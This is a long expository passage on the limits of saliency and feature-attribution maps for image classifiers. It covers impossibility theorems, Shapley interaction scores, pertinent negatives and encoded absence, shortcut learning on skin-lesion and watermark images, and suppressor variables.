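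Changing coordinates can also give two classifiers the same attributions when their pixel maps differ. Suppose an image has two white pixels, a = b = 1. One classifier computes a²/2, using only the left pixel, and another computes b²/2, using only the right. In pixel coordinates, Integrated Gradients correctly gives (½, 0) and (0, ½). In sum-and-difference coordinates, both classifiers get (½, 0) because the difference between the pixels is zero. The same thing happens wherever a patch of a photograph is perfectly even. Its detail coefficients are zero, so the integrated version of WAM gives them no importance, and the map cannot show which part of the patch the network used.

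## Different models with the same map: how pixels combine

A map gives each pixel, colour or wavelet coefficient a separate number, but a model can combine these inputs in ways that separate numbers do not show. For instance, a network may need both the eggs and the chopsticks to recognise a bowl of ramen, or either one may be enough. A map that is equally bright on both objects fits both cases, but only in the second would the network still recognise the dish without the chopsticks.

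### AND, OR and the average

Three classifiers each take two pixels as input, and each pixel is either off (0) or on (1). AND outputs 1 only if both pixels are on, OR outputs 1 if at least one is on, and the third classifier outputs the average of the two pixels. All three output 1 when both pixels are on and 0 when both are off.

Shapley values average each pixel's effect over all orders in which the pixels can be added. With AND, adding the first pixel changes nothing, and adding the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each pixel is second in one of the two orders, so each gets ½. With OR, the first pixel raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each pixel again gets ½. With the average, each pixel adds ½ in either order, so each also gets ½.

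| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with both pixels on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Output after switching one pixel off | 0 | 1 | ½ |

The ½ is the share of the output that would disappear with the pixel only for the average, so a viewer who reads it that way would be wrong about the other two classifiers. Integrated Gradients also gives all three the same attributions, (½, ½) from a black baseline, if the classifiers are extended to grey values as x₁x₂, x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2.

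Occlusion does distinguish the three, with drops in output of (1, 1), (0, 0) and (½, ½). But it gives OR the same map as a classifier that always outputs 1. It also gives AND the same map as a classifier that outputs 1 whenever the two pixels match, although these two differ on the black image. The Shapley values of the matching classifier are (0, 0), because each pixel lowers the output by 1 if it is added first and raises it by 1 if it is added last. A Shapley value of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores the pixel.

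### The impossibility theorems

These examples could be oddities of very small images. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general for a large family of methods. The theorems concern methods with two properties:

- A method is *complete* if its scores satisfy completeness. If the baseline is a distribution of images instead of a single one, the model's average output over it takes the place of the output at the baseline.
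- A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is just a sum of one-pixel functions, f(x) = Σ f_j(x_j), each pixel gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients has both properties. SHAP, a popular implementation of Shapley values, also has them in its usual version, which fills in absent features with values from the training data.

The theorems also assume a rich enough class of models. For any behaviour near the pixel's current value, the class must contain models that behave that way there and continue in straight lines elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this condition. Some such condition is necessary, because the usual methods recover the behaviour of a purely linear model exactly. The baseline must also have some weight outside the neighbourhood of the pixel's current value, so if the baseline is black, the pixel can't be nearly black.

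Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of a map as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether brightening a pixel would raise the score (the null hypothesis) or lower it (the alternative). The user sees only the map and applies some rule to it, which may include a coin toss. The specificity of the rule is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that is true. Its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. Both refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For every complete and linear method, and every rule,

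$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user can reach this limit by ignoring the map and rejecting the null hypothesis with probability τ, which gives a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. In this sense, the map is "no better than random guessing".

The proof constructs two models that behave in opposite ways but have the same map. Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.8, the baseline is black, and the question is whether the output rises or falls as the pixel's brightness x increases from 0.7 to 0.9. One model outputs x, which rises, and the other outputs 1.6 − x, which falls. Both output 0.8 for the actual image. Below 0.7, each model's output follows a straight line down to 0.3 at black. By completeness, both attributions are 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If no other pixel affects the output, the rest of the map is zero for both models. A rule that answers "rising" 90 percent of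 the time for this map is therefore right 90 percent of the time about the rising model and 10 percent of the time about the falling one.

Raising or lowering either model's output at the black baseline could produce any attribution score without changing the model's behavior near the image. So a positive score does not imply that brightening the pixel would increase the output, and two models that behave identically near the image can have very different scores.

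### Which questions and methods the theorems cover

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three tasks:

- *Local behaviour*: does a very small change in the feature affect the output?
- *Spurious features*: does the output depend at all on a feature that it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?
- *Recourse*: in which direction should someone change a feature to get a better decision, such as approval of a loan?

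An extended version of the theorem covers groups of features, so looking at a whole region instead of one pixel does not avoid the problem. Changing coordinates does not avoid it either. The integrated version of the wavelet method WAM is Integrated Gradients applied to wavelet coefficients, so the same argument limits what we can infer from its scores about the effect of changing a coefficient.

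The theorems do not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. For small enough changes to the input, the gradient always correctly describes the model's local behaviour; in the example above, it is 1 for the rising model and −1 for the falling one. This is not guaranteed for larger changes. Bilodeau and colleagues do not prove a result for conditional SHAP, which fills in absent features with values that are probable given the others. They expect a similar result but say that it would need a different proof.

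The theorem is about the worst model in a class, and training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. One is a calculation for curves of the form axⁿ − x, with the coefficient a drawn at random from a bell curve. Under their choice of input and baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

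The other is an experiment with real networks. The researchers trained ten networks on each of three standard collections of small images and examined ten pixels in each of 20 test images. They varied each pixel by up to 10 percent of its range, recorded the effect on the output, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted that effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance for both recourse and spurious features. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were also close to chance, although these three sometimes did much better on tabular data.

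The image results are weaker evidence against saliency maps than they seem. A single pixel is a hard test because changing it probably has little effect on most photographs, and users rarely ask about one pixel. The experiment did not test whether maps predict the effect of changing a larger region. It does show that a map may not be useful even when the theorem does not apply to it.

### Running the model again

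Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a pixel matters, for example, one can set it to n random values within a distance δ and see whether the output ever moves. Suppose the output can change at most L times as fast as the pixel, and only effects of at least ε are of interest. According to their theorem, this test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

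$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

That formula gives a detection rate of 92 percent after five runs if L = 1, the pixel changes by 5 percent and the effect is 1 percent. For ten pixels together, such as those of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect more than 90 percent of effects. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody could search a whole photograph this way.

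In the two-pixel example, running each classifier on the image (0, 1) shows whether it still works without the left pixel. AND outputs 0, OR outputs 1 and the average outputs ½. A run on (0, 0) separates AND from the matching classifier. Running the ramen network on the photograph without the eggs, without the chopsticks and without either would show whether it needs both objects, which a map of separate scores does not show. The result would hold only for that photograph and the chosen way of filling the gaps.

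### Correlated features and retrained models

Models that make the same predictions can also have different maps. Suppose two pixels are always on or off together in the training images. A classifier that uses only the left pixel fits the data as well as one that uses only the right pixel, but their Shapley values for a white image are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem about rankings of features by their overall importance in a dataset. Their paper is a preprint that has not gone through peer review. They ask for three things from a ranking:

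- It is faithful: it puts the features in the order of their importance in the model.
- It is stable: it stays the same when someone retrains the model.
- It ranks every pair, with no ties. The paper calls this "complete", which has nothing to do with scores that add up to the output.

If two acceptable models put some pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can meet all three requirements, because a fixed ranking that orders the pair either way is unfaithful to one of the models. Caraker and colleagues argue that random training produces such models for any correlated features that the algorithm and the data treat symmetrically, though they describe one step of this argument as informal. The problem disappears if the features are uncorrelated, if training always yields the same model, or if the algorithm is built to favor certain features. One can also accept ties, as their own method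 does by averaging the importance scores of many models.

Their data suggest that correlation alone is not enough to make two features change places in the importance ranking. They trained 50 tree-based models on measurements of breast tumours, using a different random seed each time. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48 percent of the comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed places in only 2 percent. With 20 small neural networks, 87 percent of feature pairs changed places in more than a tenth of the comparisons. When they recalculated the SHAP values for a single network with different samples of background data, only 11 percent of pairs were that unstable, so retraining seems to account for most of the instability.

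All of this concerns tabular data and rankings for a whole dataset. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so maps of single images probably change between training runs too, but Caraker and colleagues did not test that.

### Scores for pairs of pixels

Instead of asking a separate question each time, one can add a score for each pair of pixels. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, base theirs on the difference

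$$F(\{1,2\}) - F(\{1\}) - F(\{2\}) + F(\varnothing)$$

where F(S) is the output when only the pixels in S are present. It is positive if the pixels achieve more together than separately, and negative if they overlap. In this index, a single pixel's score is just what it adds to the empty image. The index separates all four of the two-pixel classifiers:

| Classifier | Left pixel | Right pixel | Pair | Sum |
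|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Matching | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The sums equal the output for the white image minus the output for the black one, so the scores are complete. An older formula, the Shapley interaction index, keeps the ordinary Shapley values and adds pair scores. For AND that gives ½ + ½ + 1 = 2, twice the output. *Faith-Shap* (2022) explains that the single-pixel scores already account for the whole output, so none of it is left to assign to pairs.

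With more pixels, the effect of a pair depends on which other pixels are on. Take a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of four pixels are on. When the other two pixels are off, a pair has a difference of 1, because both pixels in the pair must be on for the output to be 1. When exactly one of the others is on, the difference is −1, because either pixel in the pair is enough. The pair score averages these cases, so it depends on the weights used. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives every pair 1/6. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) describes this disagreement for majority functions of any size.

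Pair scores also fail when three pixels matter only together. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that outputs 1 if an odd number of three pixels are on. If any of the pixels are replaced with random values, the output averages ½, so no single pixel or pair has any effect without the rest. Depending on the formula, the pair scores are either zero, which hides the effect, or plus or minus ¼, which attributes it to pairs. Scores for trios would solve this case, but they would fail in the same way when four pixels matter only together.

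### The cost of interactions, and how to draw them

An exact pair score requires the model's output for every subset of pixels, and the number of subsets doubles with each added pixel. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest sampling random orders, or calculating interactions only among features with high individual scores. The second shortcut could miss the features that matter only together. For example, it would discard both pixels of the matching classifier because their Shapley values are zero.

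*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) presents MoXI, a method that reduces computation by looking for one good group of pixels instead of scoring every group. MoXI divides the photograph into patches and hides them all. It then reveals the patch that raises the network's confidence most, keeps it visible, and repeats the search with the remaining patches. Sumiyasu and colleagues show that each choice maximises the patch's own contribution plus its interaction with the patches already visible. For a grid of 14 by 14 patches, the whole search takes at most 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 runs of the network, whereas scoring every subset of patches would take 2¹⁹⁶.

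The MoXI paper illustrates why interactions are needed by using a sum in which repeated numbers count once, so that 2, 2 and 1 make 3. Each number has a Shapley value of 1, yet removing one of the 2s leaves the total unchanged, while removing the 1 lowers it to 2. MoXI would reveal a 2, then the 1, and finally the redundant 2.

In a photograph of a duck on the sea, ordinary maps highlighted only the duck, while MoXI also chose patches of water. Given only MoXI's top-ranked 4 percent of patches, the network classified 90 percent of a set of ImageNet photographs correctly. Given the patches with the highest Shapley values instead, it classified 25 percent correctly. This comparison favours MoXI, because its search maximises nearly the same quantity that the test measures, but it still shows that the patches that score highest individually can work poorly as a group.

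Interactions between pixels are also hard to display. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has almost 50 million pairs, so each pixel would need a separate map of its interactions with all the others. *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) averages each pixel's interactions with its near neighbours and shows the averages as a heatmap. The heatmap looks like the original image, mainly because pixels near edges have lower averages, but it doesn't show which pixels interact. MoXI colours patches by the order in which it selects them, which doesn't show whether the water helped by itself or only together with the duck.

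In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) use second derivatives to look for interacting pixels. These derivatives measure how the effect of one pixel changes as another pixel changes. They group the interacting pixels into sets, give each set a score, and combine the scores into a single saliency map. Because the scores are never negative, the map cannot show whether the pixels in a set work like AND or OR.

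## Decisions that rest on something missing from the image

Scores for pixels, pairs of pixels and groups of patches all apply to what is in the picture, but a model's decision can also depend on what is absent. For instance, a network may label a dog as an Irish setter partly because the photograph contains nothing typical of a Sussex spaniel, a similar breed. A pixel-relevance map can highlight the setter's snout and feet, but it can't highlight spaniel features that aren't in the photograph.

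People also use what is missing as evidence. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills. The symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. Doctors call a missing symptom of this kind a pertinent negative.

### Digits on a black background

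Dhurandhar and colleagues searched for pertinent negatives in images of handwritten digits. For one picture of a 3, they found a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the 3 into a 5, so the label depended on that line being absent. Their method looks for the smallest addition δ to the image x₀ that changes the label, by minimising

$$c\, f(x_0+\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

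The first term falls as another class's score overtakes that of the original class. The next two keep the addition faint and limited to a few pixels. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce real digits, and it copies unrealistic ones badly, so the last term is lower for images that look like digits. The search can only brighten pixels.

A pertinent negative is a feature, such as a line, whose absence from the image supports the label. It differs from a pixel with negative relevance, which is in the image and counts against the label.

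This approach works for digits because a black pixel means that nothing is there, but no pixel value has that meaning in a colour photograph. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2019) point out that brightening a dark object on a light background makes the object disappear, although the method would count this as adding something. Their version adds recognisable attributes from a list, such as glasses or a moustache, and uses an image generator to draw the result. It can therefore detect only the absence of attributes on that list.

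Plain gradients can sometimes point to missing things as well. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) noticed that a text classifier's gradients picked out words that were not in the document but would have changed the prediction. The classifier's input had a separate place for each of 5,000 words, present or not. A photograph has no such place for a missing spaniel. Drawing one would mean changing thousands of pixels together, and a gradient measures only the effect of a small change to each pixel separately.

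### Encoded absence

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, define absence for a single neuron, one of the units inside a network, instead of for a whole decision. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

Here f_j is the activation of neuron j, C is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and x is the rest of the image, which stays the same.

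A neuron that responds to the absence of a concept is easy to build. It needs a negative weight from a detector of the concept and a source of positive activation. For example, a neuron could compute ReLU(s − 2p), where s is the output of a detector for setter fur and p is the output of a detector for spaniel snouts. With setter fur and no spaniel snout (s = 1, p = 0), its activation is 1. With both, its activation is 0. Without setter fur, its activation is 0 whether or not there is a spaniel snout. Hesse and colleagues note that the positive activation can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant.

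In the photograph of the setter, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would normally attribute the neuron's whole activation of 1 to the fur. The snout detector outputs zero for both the black image and the photograph, so it contributes nothing to the difference in the neuron's activation. The scores satisfy completeness, but the map doesn't show that the neuron has a second condition.

### The green-pixel network

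Hesse and colleagues trained a very small network to separate images with one green pixel from images without one. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels and mostly black, with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. The number of these pixels followed the same distribution in both classes, so only the green pixel distinguished them. In the trained network, the "no green pixel" output had a positive weight from a detector for red and blue and a negative weight from a detector for green.

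A simplified version of that output adds 0.1 for every red or blue pixel and subtracts 2 for a green one. With ten red pixels in the image, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives these scores:

| | Image without a green pixel | Image with a green pixel |
|---|---|---|
| "No green pixel" output | 1 | −1 |
| Relevance of each red pixel | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Relevance of the green pixel | (none in the image) | −2 |
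| Relevance of each black pixel | 0 | 0 |

The first column shows the usual kind of map, which explains a class on an image of that class. It highlights only the red pixels, as did the trained network's map. Someone who saw it would probably conclude that the network recognises this class by its red and blue pixels, which are just as common in the other class.

The second column shows the remedy that Hesse and colleagues propose, non-target attribution, which computes the map for the same output on images from other classes. The green pixel then gets a large negative score. The map must keep the sign of each score, which rules out Grad-CAM and any display of absolute values.

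Occlusion would not have revealed the missing green pixel in the first image, because hiding pixels never adds a green one. MC-RISE, which paints regions in chosen colours, could reveal it if green were in the palette. In the simplified version, a baseline image with a green pixel would also work, giving a score of +2 to the black pixel at the same position. But both methods require someone to suspect beforehand that green matters.

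An inhibitory signal is not always useful evidence. In the trained network, the "green pixel" output had negative scores on the red and blue pixels, so it encoded their absence, even though those pixels carry no information about the class. The weights into the two outputs were roughly mirror images.

A related problem can arise in ordinary two-class tasks. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) describes classifiers that relied mainly on the features of one class, so the features of the other class did not matter to the decision. The maps for that other class still seemed valid at first sight because the relevance fell on the expected regions, but a test that perturbed those regions did not confirm the maps.

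### Pasting patches into photographs

To find out whether large networks also encode absences, Hesse and colleagues pasted small patches into ImageNet photographs. For each neuron in the last layer before the classification step, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. The "least activating" patches came from a search through the photographs for pieces that gave the neuron its lowest values. The table shows the mean activations for two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16:

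| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the activation by a tenth and a least activating patch lowered it by more than two thirds, so the unnatural edges of a pasted patch don't explain most of the drop. The effect was smaller in the transformer. There, Hesse and colleagues used the lowest activation at any position, because a local patch hardly changed the transformer's overall summary of the image.

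They also tested an earlier method for finding what a neuron excludes. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes neurons by logical formulas that can contain AND, OR and NOT. NOT means that the region where the neuron is active doesn't overlap with the concept, which doesn't establish that the concept suppresses the neuron. In the patch test, it apparently didn't. For the VGG19 neurons whose formulas contain NOT, patches containing the excluded concept gave a mean activation of 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches.

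Hesse and colleagues report that the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 neurons in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the transformer. These counts are less impressive than they look because nearly any neuron with some negative weights has an input that lowers its activation, and the definition counts every such case as an encoded absence.

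This suppression sometimes changes the network's decisions. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important neuron and pasted its eight least activating patches along the border. The label changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch that shows another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented every neuron from rising above its original activation, so that the patches could only suppress, the label changed in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches. Most of the 84 percent therefore seems to depend on what the patches added.

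The patches also give some idea of which features lower a neuron's activation. One neuron that was important for recognising Border collies had low activations for parts of Leonbergers, another large, long-haired breed. Hesse and colleagues repeatedly saw features of a class raise a neuron's activation and features of similar classes lower it. They present three examples with hand-picked patches, so it is hard to judge how common this pattern is.

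### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes a large collection of photographs for training networks to recognise skin cancer. Almost half of its benign images contain a large coloured patch beside the lesion, and none of the malignant ones do. The patches come from a study of moles in children, according to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025). A network can use the shortcut of labelling any image with a patch as benign.

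One remedy is to penalise the network during training for any relevance inside the patches. Ross and colleagues introduced this kind of penalty for gradients, and Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied another version to the ISIC images. Their network became slightly more accurate, and its maps no longer highlighted the patches. But no malignant lesion in either the training or the test images had a patch beside it, so the test could not show whether a patch would make the network miss a cancer.

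In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) inserted real patches into images of cancers. An ordinary network recognised 89 percent of the cancers when the images had no patch and 19 percent when they had one.

Hesse and colleagues suspected that a penalty on the maps removes only half of the shortcut. A network for this task outputs a "benign" score and a "malignant" score, and it predicts the class with the higher score. Suppose a patch raises the benign score by 2 and lowers the malignant score by 2. The usual penalty applies to the map of the correct class, which is always "benign" for the images with patches, so it can remove the first effect and leave the second. An image without a patch still has a malignant score 2 points higher than the same image with one, so the network treats the missing patch as a sign of cancer.

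To test this, they put an artificial patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of penalty, one on the benign map alone ("presence") and one on both maps ("presence and absence"). The second kind minimises

$$\mathcal L = \text{classification loss} + \lambda\left(\frac{|A_{\text{benign}}\,P|}{|P|} + \frac{|A_{\text{malignant}}\,P|}{|P|}\right)$$

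where A is the Integrated Gradients map for each output, P marks the pixels of the patch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The presence penalty leaves out the second fraction and doubles the first. The accuracies are averages over five training runs:

| Training | Patches on benign images only | No patches | Patches on malignant images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
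| Presence | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

Without a penalty, the network labelled nearly every image that lacked a patch as malignant, so its accuracy on those images was close to chance. The presence penalty improved that accuracy a lot, but the network trained with it recognised only 17 percent of the cancers when the patches were beside malignant lesions. Penalising both maps raised that figure to 43 percent.

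The usual maps would not have revealed the problem, because on images with the same bias as the training data, only 8 percent of the relevance fell inside the patches after the presence penalty and 7 percent after the double one. Testing on images without patches might not have helped either. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the experiment with the bias in only half of the training images, all three networks had accuracies of 0.82 or 0.83 on images without patches. When only the malignant images had patches, their accuracies were 0.41, 0.46 and 0.64. In another repeat, with a vision transformer, the second fraction helped less, raising the accuracy in this last test from 0.56 to 0.60.

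The network trained with the double penalty still missed more than half of the cancers that had a patch beside them, so Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that the penalty removed the bias is too strong. They based it on clean images, where this network and one trained without any patches both had an accuracy of 0.81. Some of the missed cancers may have a cause other than the shortcut. Nauta and colleagues retrained a network after replacing all patches in the training images with artificial skin. Inserting patches still reduced the share of cancers it recognised from 84 to 51 percent, possibly because the patches were unfamiliar. Hesse and colleagues did not report how their own network trained without patches performed on malignant images with patches, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is due to the shortcut.

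### Cost, noise and mixed neurons

With two classes, the additional maps roughly doubled the computation needed for training. Explaining all 1,000 ImageNet class outputs for each of the 50,000 validation photographs would take 50 million maps. Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the patches that activate a neuron least, then computing maps only for the photographs they came from. In a trial with ten photographs per neuron, the selected photographs had an average negative relevance of 178, compared with 112 for random photographs.

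The high value for random photographs is partly noise, so a negative score doesn't prove that a network encodes the absence of a concept. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues are another reason not to rely on the score's sign. Inserting the concept into images gives better evidence. In the skin-lesion experiment, adding a coloured patch to malignant images lowered the average malignant score from −0.06 to −0.73. The amount of negative relevance rose from 927 to 1,469, so almost two thirds of the final amount was present before the patch was added.

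Another difficulty is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Hesse and colleagues show all eight of the least activating patches for two of their three example neurons, and these patches contain a mixture of things. The definition also works for a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, but researchers are still working on how to find combinations that correspond to one concept each.

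Non-target attribution also requires images that contain the missing feature. The coloured patches were easy to study because they appear in thousands of benign images. Testing whether a skin classifier treats the absence of surgical ink as a sign of a benign lesion would require photographs that contain ink.

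## Whether a highlighted region carries information about the answer

The best-known shortcut that a pixel-relevance map helped to uncover is a photographer's watermark. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small local patterns and passes them to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 82 percent for the deep network and 80 percent for the Fisher vector classifier.

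The deep network's LRP maps highlighted the horse and its rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted mostly the bottom left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the tags when the collection became a benchmark.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. It also classified a picture of a sports car on a meadow as a horse after they added the tag to it. Removing the tag did not change the deep network's prediction or map.

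People often cite this case as evidence that relevance maps reveal what a model has learned. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that the watermark is also bright in the LRP maps of another deep network, VGG16, and takes this as confirmation that VGG16 had learned the same shortcut. But Lapuschkin and colleagues had more than a bright corner to support the original finding, because they also counted the tags and edited the pictures. A bright corner in an LRP map means that the pixels there contributed to the score, but not necessarily that they contain information about the label.

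### A wall that records the lighting

A model can need a pixel that contains no information about the label. Suppose a camera photographs objects in front of a blank wall, and the label z is 1 for a light object and −1 for a dark one. The lighting varies from picture to picture and adds an amount d to every pixel. If we measure brightness from an average grey, so that values can be negative, a pixel on the object and a pixel on the wall have the values

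$$x_1 = z + d, \qquad x_2 = d.$$

The wall pixel alone doesn't help predict the label, because the lighting has nothing to do with the object. The object pixel alone predicts the label unreliably, since a dark object in strong light can be brighter than a light object in weak light. But x₁ − x₂ = z, so a linear model with weights 1 and −1 is always right. The wall pixel is a suppressor, a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature.

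| Label z | Lighting d | Object pixel x₁ | Wall pixel x₂ | Output | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The relevance scores here are gradient times input. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and the basic LRP rule give the same scores because the model is linear. In the last two rows, the wall pixel gets all the positive relevance for the correct answer and the object pixel gets negative relevance. The plain gradient is no better, because the weights 1 and −1 suggest that both features contribute equally, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) points out.

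A suppressor can even have the larger weight. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), analyse a more general version of this example. Both pixels contain random noise, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c, and only the first pixel also contains the label. The weights of the best possible classifier then satisfy

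$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}.$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise is three times as strong in the first pixel, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large as the informative pixel's.

Wilming and colleagues work out what many explanation methods return for this classifier and find that the gradient, LRP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the usual versions of SHAP all give the suppressor a nonzero score. Their printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared pixel values, which can't be right for a linear model. The correct score is the weight times the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline, so it is zero only when the suppressor equals its baseline.

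The few methods that assign the suppressor zero relevance all use statistics of the data. The simplest, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the pixel and the model's output. In the wall example, the output z varies with x₁ and is unrelated to x₂, so Pattern gives the object pixel 1 and the wall pixel 0.

### The statistical association property

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that attribution methods should meet a formal requirement, the statistical association property:

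$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y$$

Here e_j is the score of feature x_j, y is the label, and the crossed-out symbol means that x_j and y are not statistically independent. A method may mark a feature as important only if the feature, taken alone, is associated with the label. The underlying definition of importance comes from *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), which reports that many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data with suppressors.

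The requirement only prevents false alarms, where a map highlights a region that carries no information about the answer. A blank map satisfies it, and so does a map that highlights a horse's coat but misses the watermark.

Haufe and colleagues defend the property by considering what people use explanations for. If a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, it may be discriminating, or it may be using sex to remove an unwanted influence from another feature. A medical model may use a patient's age only because normal blood pressure depends on age. A scientist who saw the age score could wrongly conclude that age itself is related to the disease. In photographs, lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the subject can be suppressors.

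A method cannot have this property if it uses only the model and the image. In a second collection of pictures, x₁ and x₂ vary independently and the label is 1 whenever x₁ is larger. The same model, x₁ − x₂, also classifies all of these pictures correctly, and the image (3, 2) gets the same scores, 3 and −2. But now the second pixel contains information, because a high value makes the label −1 more likely. The model, the image and the map are identical in both cases, so determining whether the second pixel is informative requires the data.

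Taken literally, though, the property excludes too much. Suppose each pixel is on or off at random, and the label is 1 when two particular pixels match. Those two pixels fully determine the label, but neither is associated with it alone, so a method with the property would have to give both a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition applies to one feature at a time and leave interacting features to future work. Haufe and colleagues list discovering interactions between genes as a purpose of explanations, which would require a broader definition.

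### A watermark on cats and dogs

The wall example shows that a highlighted region can be uninformative, but not how often this happens with real photographs. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested it with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They added a light, translucent logo with some text near the top of the pictures and trained networks on three versions of the collection:

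- In the *shortcut* version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had the watermark.
- In the *balanced* version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- In the *clean* version, no picture had it.

They trained 25 small convolutional networks for each version, using five random starting points on each of five random splits of the data. The table shows the average AUROC, which is the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher "dog" score than a random cat image. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

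| Training images | Shortcut test images | Balanced test images | Clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first row confirms that the networks learned the shortcut, since their performance fell once the watermark no longer indicated dogs. The balanced networks did equally well on all three kinds of test images.

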